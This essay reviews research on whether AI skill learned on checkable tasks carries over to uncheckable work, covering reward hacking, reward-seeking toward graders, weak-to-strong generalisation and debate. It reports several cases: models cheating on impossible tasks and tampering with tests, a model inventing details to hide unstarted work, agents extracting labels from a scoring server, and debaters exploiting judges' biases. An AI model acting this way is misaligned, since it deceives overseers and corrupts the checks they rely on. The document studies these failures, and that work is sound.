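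A commenter who works at an AI lab accepted that the behaviours were real, and more common than they had thought, but objected to the emphasis. The commenter pointed out that current models don't seem to scheme and generally admit mistakes when asked directly. A few years ago many people had expected worse from models this capable, so the commenter thought this should count as good news. Greenblatt mostly agreed but thought the news was modest. He would have given only about a 2% chance of scheming at this level of ability, so not finding any did little to change his view.

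Another commenter challenged the claim about admitting mistakes with a case from an Anthropic safety report. A user asked Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, why part of a job was taking so long. The model had never started that part, but it invented technical details and said that checking on the work would delay it further. The lab employee replied that early versions of Mythos Preview had in rare cases tried to hide mistakes, but believed that the final version no longer did. The commenter doubted that the report supports this.

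### Cheating on tasks that have tests

Models also cheat where automatic tests exist, so missing checks can't be the whole explanation. Some of the clearest measurements come from impossible tasks, where any apparent success must be false, so researchers can count the cheating without judging the quality of the work. Greenblatt gives a rate of about 20% for Mythos Preview, even with clear instructions not to cheat, and says that earlier models had similar rates. Lack of ability explains why the model had no solution, but not why it cheated instead of reporting that it had none.

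In June 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same agent setup. In one task the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

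Training can produce this behaviour without anyone intending it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four small training games, each with a loophole, such as a score that only roughly measured success. Models often learned to exploit the loophole without being told to. Redwood Research trained two larger models on programming tasks with automatic tests, and both learned to tamper with the tests instead of solving the problems.

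In these cases the tests weren't really checks, because the models could change them and so change the results. Surgeons have fewer opportunities to do this. The Michigan surgeons in Birkmeyer and colleagues' study, for example, couldn't improve their complication rates by rewriting the register, because outsiders audited it.

This evidence fits premise 4 if the underlying problem is a gap between the score and the quality of the work. That gap is probably widest where nobody can check the work, but a badly protected test can also create it. So a developer can't assume that a model has had a verified training stage just because a program did the scoring.

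### Models that aim at the grader

A model trained on flawed tests could learn a few specific tricks, or it could learn a general tendency to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call the general tendency reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

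The researchers changed what a model believed about the grader to see whether its behaviour would change too. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete a programming task only by breaking that promise.

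The models were intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. Before it read any of the documents, the late version already broke the promise close to 87% of the time.

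Højmark and colleagues ran similar comparisons on neutral matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Over four stages of training, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership or a fictional European law. Little changed when the conflict was between two other parties, which makes it less likely that later versions had simply become more responsive to whatever they read. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

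They also applied the method to Redwood's two cheating models. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other after Redwood's training. The documents never mentioned test tampering, so the models seem to have learned more than how to tamper with tests.

A plausible explanation for the increase during training is that knowing what the grader wants helps on almost any task, so varied training keeps rewarding it. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, each tenfold drop in how common reward-seeking is at the start multiplies the diversity of training needed for it to take over by about the same factor. Training can reinforce only traits that already appear in a model's outputs, as Soubki and colleagues also note, but both early and late versions of o3 sometimes looked for the grading material.

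Nobody yet knows how general the result is. It comes from one training run, and vigji (2026) failed to reproduce it in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, which tested Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards. Olmo's training may have differed enough to avoid the problem, or the measurement may not have worked. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get the artificial documents to work, and they warn that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This could help explain why two training runs differ.

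Related signs appear in newer models that went through all of their developers' training. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports on two of them. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal state found signs that the model was taking a grader into account, although neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned one. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. It had apparently been getting some of its reward by keeping track of the grader.

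A model that aims to please its grader will mostly do good work if the grader can tell good work from bad. On work that is hard to check, such as a ten-year drug programme or a safety assessment, the same model would produce whatever the grader finds convincing. Højmark and colleagues tested mostly short programming tasks, so they can't say how often this happens on longer work. Measuring it there would be harder, partly because models recall the artificial documents less reliably in complicated settings. Counting convincing failures like those Wen and colleagues found also requires someone who knows which outputs are wrong.

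## Whether skill learned on checkable tasks carries over

Surgeons operate on patients whose anatomy differs from anything they practised on, and engineers build bridges at sites where nobody has built before. Some students become better than the people who taught them. So people can evidently apply skills they learned on checked tasks to cases nobody has tested them on. If AI systems can do this too, premise 3 fails, because developers could train them on tasks with reliable checks and then ask them for economic strategies or safety assessments.

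### Widening the range of tasks

In *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's Dario Amodei began a version of this argument with the history of language models. OpenAI trained GPT-1, as he remembers it, on a small collection of fan fiction, and getting better at that text didn't help much with other kinds. GPT-2 learned from text from across the internet and began to do things nobody had trained it to do. For example, it could continue a list of house sizes and prices, in effect doing a crude linear regression.

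Amodei expects reinforcement learning to repeat this. Developers began with maths competitions, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks. They aim for enough variety that the model can cope with tasks outside the set, rather than trying to cover every skill.

Patel objected that putting so much emphasis on verification implies doubt that models generalise, since people get good at things both with and without a verifiable reward. Amodei replied that models already show "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't". He gave a 90% chance of what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center within ten years. His one "little bit of fundamental uncertainty" concerned tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel. The commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* mostly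 agrees with Amodei but adds that skills tend to work less well outside the range of tasks used in training.

The history of GPT-2 only partly supports Amodei. GPT-2 learned by predicting the next word, and any text can be used to check such predictions, so OpenAI could train it on almost any kind of writing. Developers who widen the range of checkable tasks can't add ten-year economic strategies in the same way, because there is no answer to check them against. GPT-2 had to generalize between kinds of text it had seen, whereas a model trained only on checkable tasks would have to generalize beyond them to tasks that can't be checked.

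### Transfer between tasks that someone can score

Skill does carry over between checkable tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), researchers trained the coding model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 expert-built tasks, and its scores on six outside benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. After comparing its work before and after training, they concluded that it had learned a way of finishing work but little about the subject matter, which it mostly knew already. That is encouraging because finishing work is useful almost everywhere, but all six benchmarks could be scored, so the results don't show whether the skill carries over to tasks that can't be checked.

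In *Where and What to Reward*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether skill learned on checkable tasks carries over to open-ended conversation. They trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each, varying the prompts and the source of the reward. An AI judge scored the conversations by comparing each copy's answers with another model's.

| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
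|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths problems, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Questions from many subjects, checked answers | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Chat prompts, scored by a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on maths questions with checked answers improved conversation scores by 25.6 points, 45% of the improvement from training on chat directly. Adding other subjects raised the gain by only about 5 points more. Another model, trained with 46 times as many checked questions, reached 30.3. These results count somewhat against Amodei's expectation, although the models were small and the wider set still consisted of questions with short, definite answers.

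The conversation column measures approval rather than verified quality. The chat-trained model was trained with a reward model that predicts people's preferences, then tested on a benchmark that also measures preferences. It may have become better at conversation, or partly just better at appealing to judges. It kept its lead on another benchmark when Yin and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting, so longer answers alone don't explain the lead.

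The bottom row also supports the case for approval. The reward model was never given a correct answer, yet training on it improved maths almost as much as checking did. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned something about correctness. The model being trained probably also had much of the ability already, since most of the gains in maths and code came with only 1,000 prompts. Approval seems able to draw out such ability when the judge is fairly good, but this doesn't show that it can do so for work that judges get systematically wrong.

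Skill transfers unevenly even between checkable subjects. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers specialist models in maths, code, database queries and general reasoning. The researchers calculated a guaranteed minimum accuracy for each specialist in each of the other three subjects. Nine of the 12 combinations improved on the original model. Maths training helped the other subjects most, but training on the others did nothing for maths or made it worse.

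### From easy problems to hard ones

A developer could also train on problems within one subject that are easy enough to check, and hope that the skill extends to problems that are too hard to check. This is called *easy-to-hard generalisation*, and studies disagree about how well it works. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of them. Hase and colleagues found that training on easy examples did nearly as well on hard tests as training on hard ones. Sun and colleagues found that a model trained on easy problems may fail to solve hard ones, even though a reward model trained on easy problems can judge answers to them. Pikus and colleagues got their best results from training on the hardest examples.

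Kordi and colleagues suspected that part of the confusion came from letting people decide what counts as hard. They borrowed a method from educational testing and treated thousands of language models as the students. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty β, the probability of a correct answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

Under the formula, a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and about a 12% chance when the question is two points harder. The researchers fitted the formula to existing test results to give every question a difficulty score, then sorted the questions in each of six datasets into ten levels. They trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others.

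Training helped most on problems close in difficulty to the training problems, and less as the gap widened. When the gap was wide, the model sometimes did worse than before training. Human measures of difficulty, such as a question's school grade, were mostly a poor guide to what was hard for models. So a developer who has checked a model on problems people find easy can't assume that problems that look slightly harder are only slightly harder for the model.

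These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy given answers, on models with at most 14 billion parameters. Skills learned through reinforcement learning may carry over more widely. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) cites work in which reinforcement learning on maths improved a wide range of other abilities, while fine-tuning on maths improved them little. It also cites DeepSeek-R1, which wrote strong fiction after reinforcement learning mostly on reasoning tasks. Bowkis and colleagues would give the fiction example little weight, because people can judge writing well enough to train models on it directly.

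### A weak teacher and a strong student

The student who surpasses a teacher has a close counterpart in AI research. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know what would happen when people supervised models more capable than themselves. They had no such models to study, so at OpenAI they let a small model stand in for the people and a large one for the more capable AI. The procedure, *weak-to-strong supervision*, has three steps:

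1. Train the small model on correct answers to a task, then have it label new examples. It gets some of them wrong.
2. Train the large model on the small model's labels, mistakes included.
3. Train a separate copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The result is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

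Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a copy of the student trained on correct answers is right 90% of the time. If the student trained on the teacher's labels reaches 72%, it has recovered 12 of the 30 percentage points between them, so the PGR is 0.4. The PGR would be 0 if the student copied all of the teacher's answers, including its mistakes, and 1 if it did as well as the copy trained on correct answers.

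Burns and colleagues think the student can outperform the teacher, even though it learns the task only from the teacher's labels, because the student is a large model that already learned the relevant concepts from earlier training on text. The labels only have to indicate which concept to apply. Early experiments also suggested that students do better when the teacher's errors are hard to imitate. If the errors follow a simple pattern, such as always preferring the longer answer, the student can learn that pattern.

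On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. The researchers improved on this by adding a term to the training objective that reinforces a student's confident predictions when the teacher disagrees. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

They did much worse when the student was learning to be a reward model, usually recovering about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, called this the task he cared about most and took the result as some evidence that RLHF won't scale once people are the weak supervisors. He added that this is reasoning by analogy, since people aren't small models.

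Burns and colleagues also tried training models in a chain. They used the smallest model to train a slightly larger one, which they then used to train a still larger one. This helped on chess puzzles, made only a small difference on language tasks and had no effect on reward modelling.

When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the training data, because it began to learn the teacher's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR on reward modelling by about 5 percentage points, but the researchers could identify that moment only from the correct answers. A developer with only a weak teacher's labels would see the student agree with its teacher more and more.

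The experiment may be too easy in some ways. The student models had been trained on plenty of text by people who could do these tasks well, so they already had the ability to be drawn out. No such examples would exist for a superhuman skill. Future models will also have been trained on an enormous amount of text about how people think, which could make human errors easier to imitate than a small model's errors.

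### Nine agents and a scoring server

Anthropic later gave the problem to its own models. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion to judge which of two chat answers was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results on a forum, and reached 0.97. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

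The comparison slightly overstates the agents' performance, because they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and so partly practise on the test. Their methods' results on other tasks are a better guide. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on judging maths solutions and 0.47 on judging code, the latter still twice the score of the human-tuned methods. The second method tested scored 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's own untrained judgement, which was much weaker for code.

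The researchers also tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls it the most effective method, but according to the technical account, the method tested was one that had scored 0.78 on the chat data. It estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong and relies on the student's initial prediction instead. On the production data, those predictions were too weak to correct much. The researchers suspect they elicited them poorly, since they asked only for a one-letter choice with no reasoning.

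The agents gamed the scoring in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On maths, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the student to pick it, without using the teacher at all.
- On code, agents ran the programs against tests and read off which ones worked.
- Some trained with many random starting points, kept whichever scored best and built the next round on it.
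- Some extracted correct labels from the scoring server. An agent can submit the same predictions twice with one answer changed, and the version with the higher score reveals the truth about that example.

Anthropic says that it detected and disqualified such entries. It could do so because people understood the methods and could inspect them, and the server held the correct labels throughout. Those labels are also what makes a PGR possible. Without them nobody can train the ceiling model, and nobody can score the student. So the agents were working on a checkable task, even though the subject of their research was how to manage without checks. (In the chat data, the "correct" label is itself a preference between two answers, so a PGR of 0.97 means matching those preferences almost as well as a model trained on them.)

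Anthropic hopes that a sufficiently general method could help train models on fuzzier work, such as scoping a research project. The fall from 0.94 to 0.47 between two subjects with known answers suggests how much a method's success can vary. On a subject without known answers, nobody would know whether the figure was 0.9 or below zero.

A follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, better supports Amodei's point about variety. Agents developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. When they worked against three to five benchmarks at once, their best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods developed against only one benchmark didn't generalise. Improvements seem to carry over better when the checks are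 broad, at least where somebody can measure the improvement.

### Training without a teacher

Some researchers have gone further and removed the teacher. If a model has already absorbed an idea of truth from its reading, developers might be able to draw that out without giving it any labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did this by having a model label a set of examples itself and searching for the labels that maximise

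$$U = \alpha\,P - I$$

P is high when the model can predict each label from all the others, I is the number of contradictions, and α sets the weight of P relative to I. Marking every statement "true" would make the labels easy to predict, but any contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both marked true, would lower the score.

One method of training a model without labels did as well as training on correct labels in tests of truthfulness and school maths. It also matched training on correct labels at guessing whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, where the model got 80% right and people got 60%. Human labels would have held back this skill. But when the researchers secretly defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, the method did no better than chance at identifying good poems. This is unsurprising, since nothing in the model's training text would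 suggest that rule. The method finds whatever concept comes most naturally to the model, even if the developer wants a different one.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where those two differ. They tested several label-free methods and a form of easy-to-hard training that used simple comparisons of numbers. Most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy when the prompt included a character agreeing with one of two maths solutions. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly all of them sorted the statements more by political leaning than by truth. On a mixture of maths solutions and political opinions, their predictions were about as confident for the opinions as for the maths.

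Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, and some of their datasets were artificial. Combining methods helped in some cases, but not reliably. Their main worry is that these methods are most useful where correct labels don't exist, so a failure could go unnoticed until it did serious damage. For example, if a model were trained on everything physicists wrote up to 1880, the claim "light travels through the aether" would be easy to predict from the rest of the training text and consistent with nearly all of it. A search for labels that fit together would presumably mark this false claim as true.

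### The step that nobody can test

Bowkis and colleagues state the general problem in terms of a true task and a *training proxy*, a related task that is easier to train on. Suppose the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. A possible proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which can be checked because the results are already known. A model that became good at this might learn a great deal about why models behave as they do. But if the existing tests all miss some form of dishonesty, training on their results won't correct the omission. Someone would have to judge the experiments the model designs to find out whether the skill had carried over, and the developer used a proxy because nobody could do that reliably.

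They see two possible solutions. A theory of generalisation could predict when skill will carry over well enough that nobody has to measure it on the true task. Alternatively, a better way of judging the true task, perhaps with AI assistance, could validate the proxy, even if it took too many resources to use in training.

Theory is not yet close to predicting whether skill learned on checkable tasks will carry over to tasks that people can't check. The guarantees in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* require labelled examples from the new subject, which the developer lacks. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on how far a student can surpass its teacher and traces them mainly to the teacher's quality and the training objective. But a developer who can't check the work also can't measure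 how good the teacher is.

Carlsmith suggests a more practical approach, which is to study generalisation by experiment. If people can evaluate physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will also manage level 3. A long run of such successes would be substantial evidence. Kordi and colleagues' results suggest that the steps in difficulty should be small, and that people may misjudge how big a step is.

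There is a decent argument that skill carries over to tasks people can't check just as it does to harder tasks they can check. The physics is the same whether or not human graders can check the answer, so there is no reason for a model that has really learned physics to fail when they can't. This argument is stronger for harder problems of the same kind than for economic strategy or an overall safety assessment, which differ from checkable tasks in more than difficulty.

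The method also assumes that the model has learned physics rather than how to satisfy the grader. Both would earn the same marks at levels 1 and 2, so success there doesn't show which the model has learned. The difference would show up at level 3, where a wrong but convincing answer would pass. There is some evidence for this worry from experiments on o3 by Apollo Research and OpenAI, in which later versions of the model increasingly sided with what they believed the grader wanted. Testers could hide that they have answers to the level 2 problems, but this helps only if the model believes they don't. Carlsmith says explicitly that the method doesn't work on models that scheme.

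Leike proposes testing a model by inserting a flaw into a piece of work and checking whether the model rates the flawed version lower than the original. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answer or how good the original is. But it is hard to make inserted flaws resemble natural ones, and in a safety assessment the most important flaws may be ones that nobody would think to insert.

### Judging the work and judging the worker

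People accept a lot of work they can't evaluate, and Carlsmith's account of how they do it explains much of the appeal of the comparison with human professionals. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can read it and try to follow the claims, which is *output-focused* evaluation. Or they can ask who wrote it, what reputation the authors have and who reviewed it. This is *process-focused* evaluation, and it's the only kind available to most readers of such a book.

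People usually judge a piece of work both by examining it and by considering who produced it. A detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because an ordinary person would struggle to invent such an alibi. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a manager who reviews an employee's code may catch honest mistakes but miss bugs that the employee has deliberately hidden. The review is good enough if the manager has other reasons to think that the employee isn't hiding any.

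A patient who trusts a surgeon relies mostly on the surgeon's training and a fair guess that the surgeon is trying to help. The same evidence supports trusting the surgeon in unusual cases the training didn't cover. People also have long experience of how doctors with this training cope on their own.

Carlsmith points out that this kind of evidence is harder to get for AI. A researcher reading a colleague's paper can usually assume that the colleague was trying to do good research, not just to pass review. That assumption is in doubt for an AI trained on approval. A new model also has no record of independent practice, and its predecessors' record may not apply to it.

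Developers can gather some evidence about AI models that isn't available for human professionals. They can test one model on thousands of cases, more than any surgeon would agree to, and every copy will have the same training. They can also look inside the model. Carlsmith gives the extreme case of a tool that could show what a model is trying to do, which would provide strong evidence about work that nobody can evaluate. Weaker tools could rule out some kinds of deception. But even perfect evidence of a model's good intentions would not show that it is competent, because people who try to get something right can still be wrong, as the physicists who believed in the aether were.

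### Where human skill stops

Human expertise carries over less well than the opening examples suggest. It often doesn't extend beyond the tasks people practised with feedback, as with auditors looking for fraud. The Michigan surgeons' ratings for gastric bypass also did not predict their overall complication rates in the easier sleeve operation.

Students who surpass their teachers also rely on outside evidence. Physicists surpassed teachers who believed in the aether because experiments, such as Michelson and Morley's, contradicted the theory. This is a good precedent for training a model on tasks where experiments can show that the teacher is wrong, but it applies poorly to safety assessments, where the model would have to surpass its teachers without such experiments.

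The comparison with human professionals best supports carry-over when new work is made of parts that people have already tested, as the Moon landings were. Much of a large software project or drug programme is also made of such parts, so a developer can reasonably hope that training on checkable tasks will carry over to most of that work. The comparison gives little support for expecting carry-over to the remaining judgements, such as which drug deserves ten years of effort or whether the next AI system is safe. Tetlock's political experts were educated and skilled in other things, but very little of that skill seems to have carried over to their long-term forecasts.

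Models may be able to apply a skill to tasks further from those they learned it on than people can. They train on far more subjects than anyone could study, and in experiments by Burns and colleagues, some student models outperformed their teacher models by a wide margin with no new evidence from the world. But those experiments are evidence only about models, and they used tasks for which the researchers had the answers.

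## Scalable oversight as a substitute for verified training

A developer who doubts that skill will carry over to tasks people can't check can try to make approval more reliable. Approval is unreliable when the judge believes something false about the work. If an AI assistant could point out the false belief, approval would track quality again, even for work the judge could not have produced. Premise 4 would then fail wherever the help was good enough. The best-known methods of scalable oversight are iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate.

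### Why judging might be easier than producing

These methods assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states this assumption explicitly and gives yes-or-no questions as an exception, since someone who can't work out the answer usually can't judge whether an answer is correct either. But if the answer has to come with an explanation, the assumption holds again, because an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to write.

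Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, extend the idea to work that people can't judge unaided. A person may miss a subtle flaw in an answer but recognise it once somebody points it out. If the claimed flaw is itself wrong, somebody else can point that out. The paper compares this to Go, where a novice can't tell whether a move is good but can watch two strong players continue from it and count the score at the end.

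TheoPhysEval provides some support for this in physics, since its experts recognised errors in their own solutions once GPT-6 Astra's answers drew attention to them.

The following example applies to all three methods. An AI system writes a 400-page report concluding that a proposed dam is safe. Its only serious error is on page 212, where a misplaced decimal point makes the rock under the dam look ten times less permeable than it is. The rock is actually permeable enough that the dam would fail. The official who has to rate the report has no engineering training and one day to review it.

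### Iterated amplification

Amplification builds answers to large questions out of answers to small ones. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed it for tasks that are too complicated for a person to evaluate directly. Following the description in OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the steps for the dam would be:

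1. The official answers many very small questions, such as whether a figure in a report matches the laboratory sheet it came from. The developer trains a model to answer such questions.
2. The official takes a slightly larger question, such as whether the table of rock measurements is right, and splits it into small ones. The model answers these, and the official combines the answers.
3. The developer trains the model to give the combined answer directly, without the official.
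4. The official uses the improved model on larger questions, such as whether water will seep under the dam, and eventually on whether the dam is safe.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes Amp(M) for a person answering with access to a model M. In the simplest version, each new model learns to imitate the person working with the previous one:

$$M_{k+1} \approx \mathrm{Amp}(M_k)$$

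The misplaced decimal point would show up in step 2 and change every answer that depends on it. The method works only if people can see how to split each task and can do the smallest pieces themselves. The model also has to be very accurate, because its mistakes feed into the larger answers too. If it gets 1% of 1,000 small questions wrong, about ten wrong answers go into the verdict on the dam.

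OpenAI tested amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network. A program combined the pieces in place of a person. The models did about as well as models trained directly on correct answers, although they had never seen any. These problems had a known and exact way of combining the pieces, which the dam may not have.

### Recursive reward modelling

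Here the official rates finished reports instead of assembling an answer. The training is ordinary RLHF, except that agents trained earlier help the official rate the work of later agents.

According to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), the first agent, A₀, learns from human feedback alone. For the dam, A₀ might learn to compare tables with their sources, and the official can judge these comparisons by looking at both. The official then rates whole reports with A₀'s help. A₀ flags an error on page 212, the official gives the report a low rating, and the next agent, A₁, learns from such ratings to write reports without these errors. A₁ could later help the official rate something larger, such as a plan for the whole river.

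### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, and one wins exactly when the other loses. Call them the author, which defends the report, and the critic:

1. The author says that the dam is safe, and the critic says that it isn't.
2. The critic says that water will seep under it. The author points to the seepage calculation, which rules this out. The critic replies that the calculation relies on a table on page 212 that doesn't match the laboratory sheet.
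3. The official compares the two figures and declares the critic the winner.
4. Training rewards the critic and penalises the author.

The official has compared two numbers instead of reading 400 pages. Irving and colleagues describe the full case for an answer as an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows a single path through it. If the critic plays well, it chooses a path that leads to the error, so the author can expect to win only with a sound report. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) supports this picture by showing, in theory, that a judge may need to inspect very little of the transcript to reach the right verdict.

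All this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can show where it is true. In their first experiment, two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple image classifier. With six pixels, this raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them, which made the classifier's job easier than the official's.

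### Testing the help on non-experts

To test whether help works, researchers need a task that the judge can't do but that the researchers have the answers to. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a design of this kind, now known as *sandwiching*, in which the model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts do the task with the model's help, and the researchers score them against the experts. For the dam, researchers could give reports to officials with no engineering training and compare their verdicts with those of dam engineers.

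*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach with a very simple form of help, a chat with an unreliable AI assistant. Participants did substantially better with the assistant than either they or the assistant did alone.

Sandwiching can test a method only on tasks that somebody can already check, because the experts supply the answers. A method that helps officials judge as well as engineers might not help engineers judge better than they already do. And if the engineers all made the same mistake, a correct verdict would count as wrong.

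Bowkis and colleagues suggest a second source of answers, research finished after the model's training data ends. Testing a method this way would be like asking people in 1880 to judge arguments about the aether and scoring their judgments by what physicists accepted after 1905. This goes further than using today's experts, but it still covers only questions that somebody has since settled.

### Debates before human judges

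Early experiments on debate gave mixed results. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. The same year, Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind found weaker and less consistent gains when the judge could see everything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the earlier success came from debaters retrieving evidence for the judge rather than from helping the judge evaluate it.

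In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues published a larger trial with people, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Each judge first chose between a true and a false statement, then read an argument and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three short turns each. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI "consultant" that defended one statement, whether it was true or not. About half the judges in each group started with a false belief about the general topic.

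The table shows the percentage of correct choices before and after, with some of the AI judges that Carro and colleagues also tested.

| Judge and method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, consultant | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| People, debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| People, debate, then a majority vote | 43.1 | 62.5 |
| People, debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9 | 90.4 |
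| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3 | 47.5 |

The improvement from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant but slightly overstates how much debate helped, because judges who ignored the debate and tossed a coin would have been right 50% of the time. With about 100 judges in each part of the study, the remaining 7.6 points could be luck. When Carro and colleagues pooled these judges with others who had read a debate before a group discussion, 61.3% were right, which is less likely to be luck.

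So debate seems to help people in a way that a single advocate doesn't. But debate judges were still wrong about two times in five, which is too often for a decision like approving a dam. Those who were at least 85% confident did better, though a quarter of them were wrong. Court judges hear trained advocates argue both sides every working day, yet James Shanteau placed them among the experts who perform poorly.

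A verdict only slightly better than chance can be enough for training if its errors are random. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested whether debaters can cause errors on purpose. In the study, 369 people judged AI-written debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used rhetoric designed to exploit a common bias, while the facts of the story stayed the same. The rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent person.

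Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the rhetoric had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric probably has a smaller effect than they measured. But training would also select for successful rhetoric, and from far more attempts.

### When an AI judge benefits

Developers can't afford a human judge for every training example, so AI models will have to do much of the judging. Elasky and colleagues paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming and logic problems. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge decided whether it was correct. In three of the five pairings, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two.

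Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where it failed, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge checked less for itself once it had a critic. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings, but it fits the earlier finding that write-ups can mislead AI reviewers, since those reviewers also relied on a claim they could have tested.

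Where debate worked, it mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers, which are the errors that training would reinforce.

### Training against the judge

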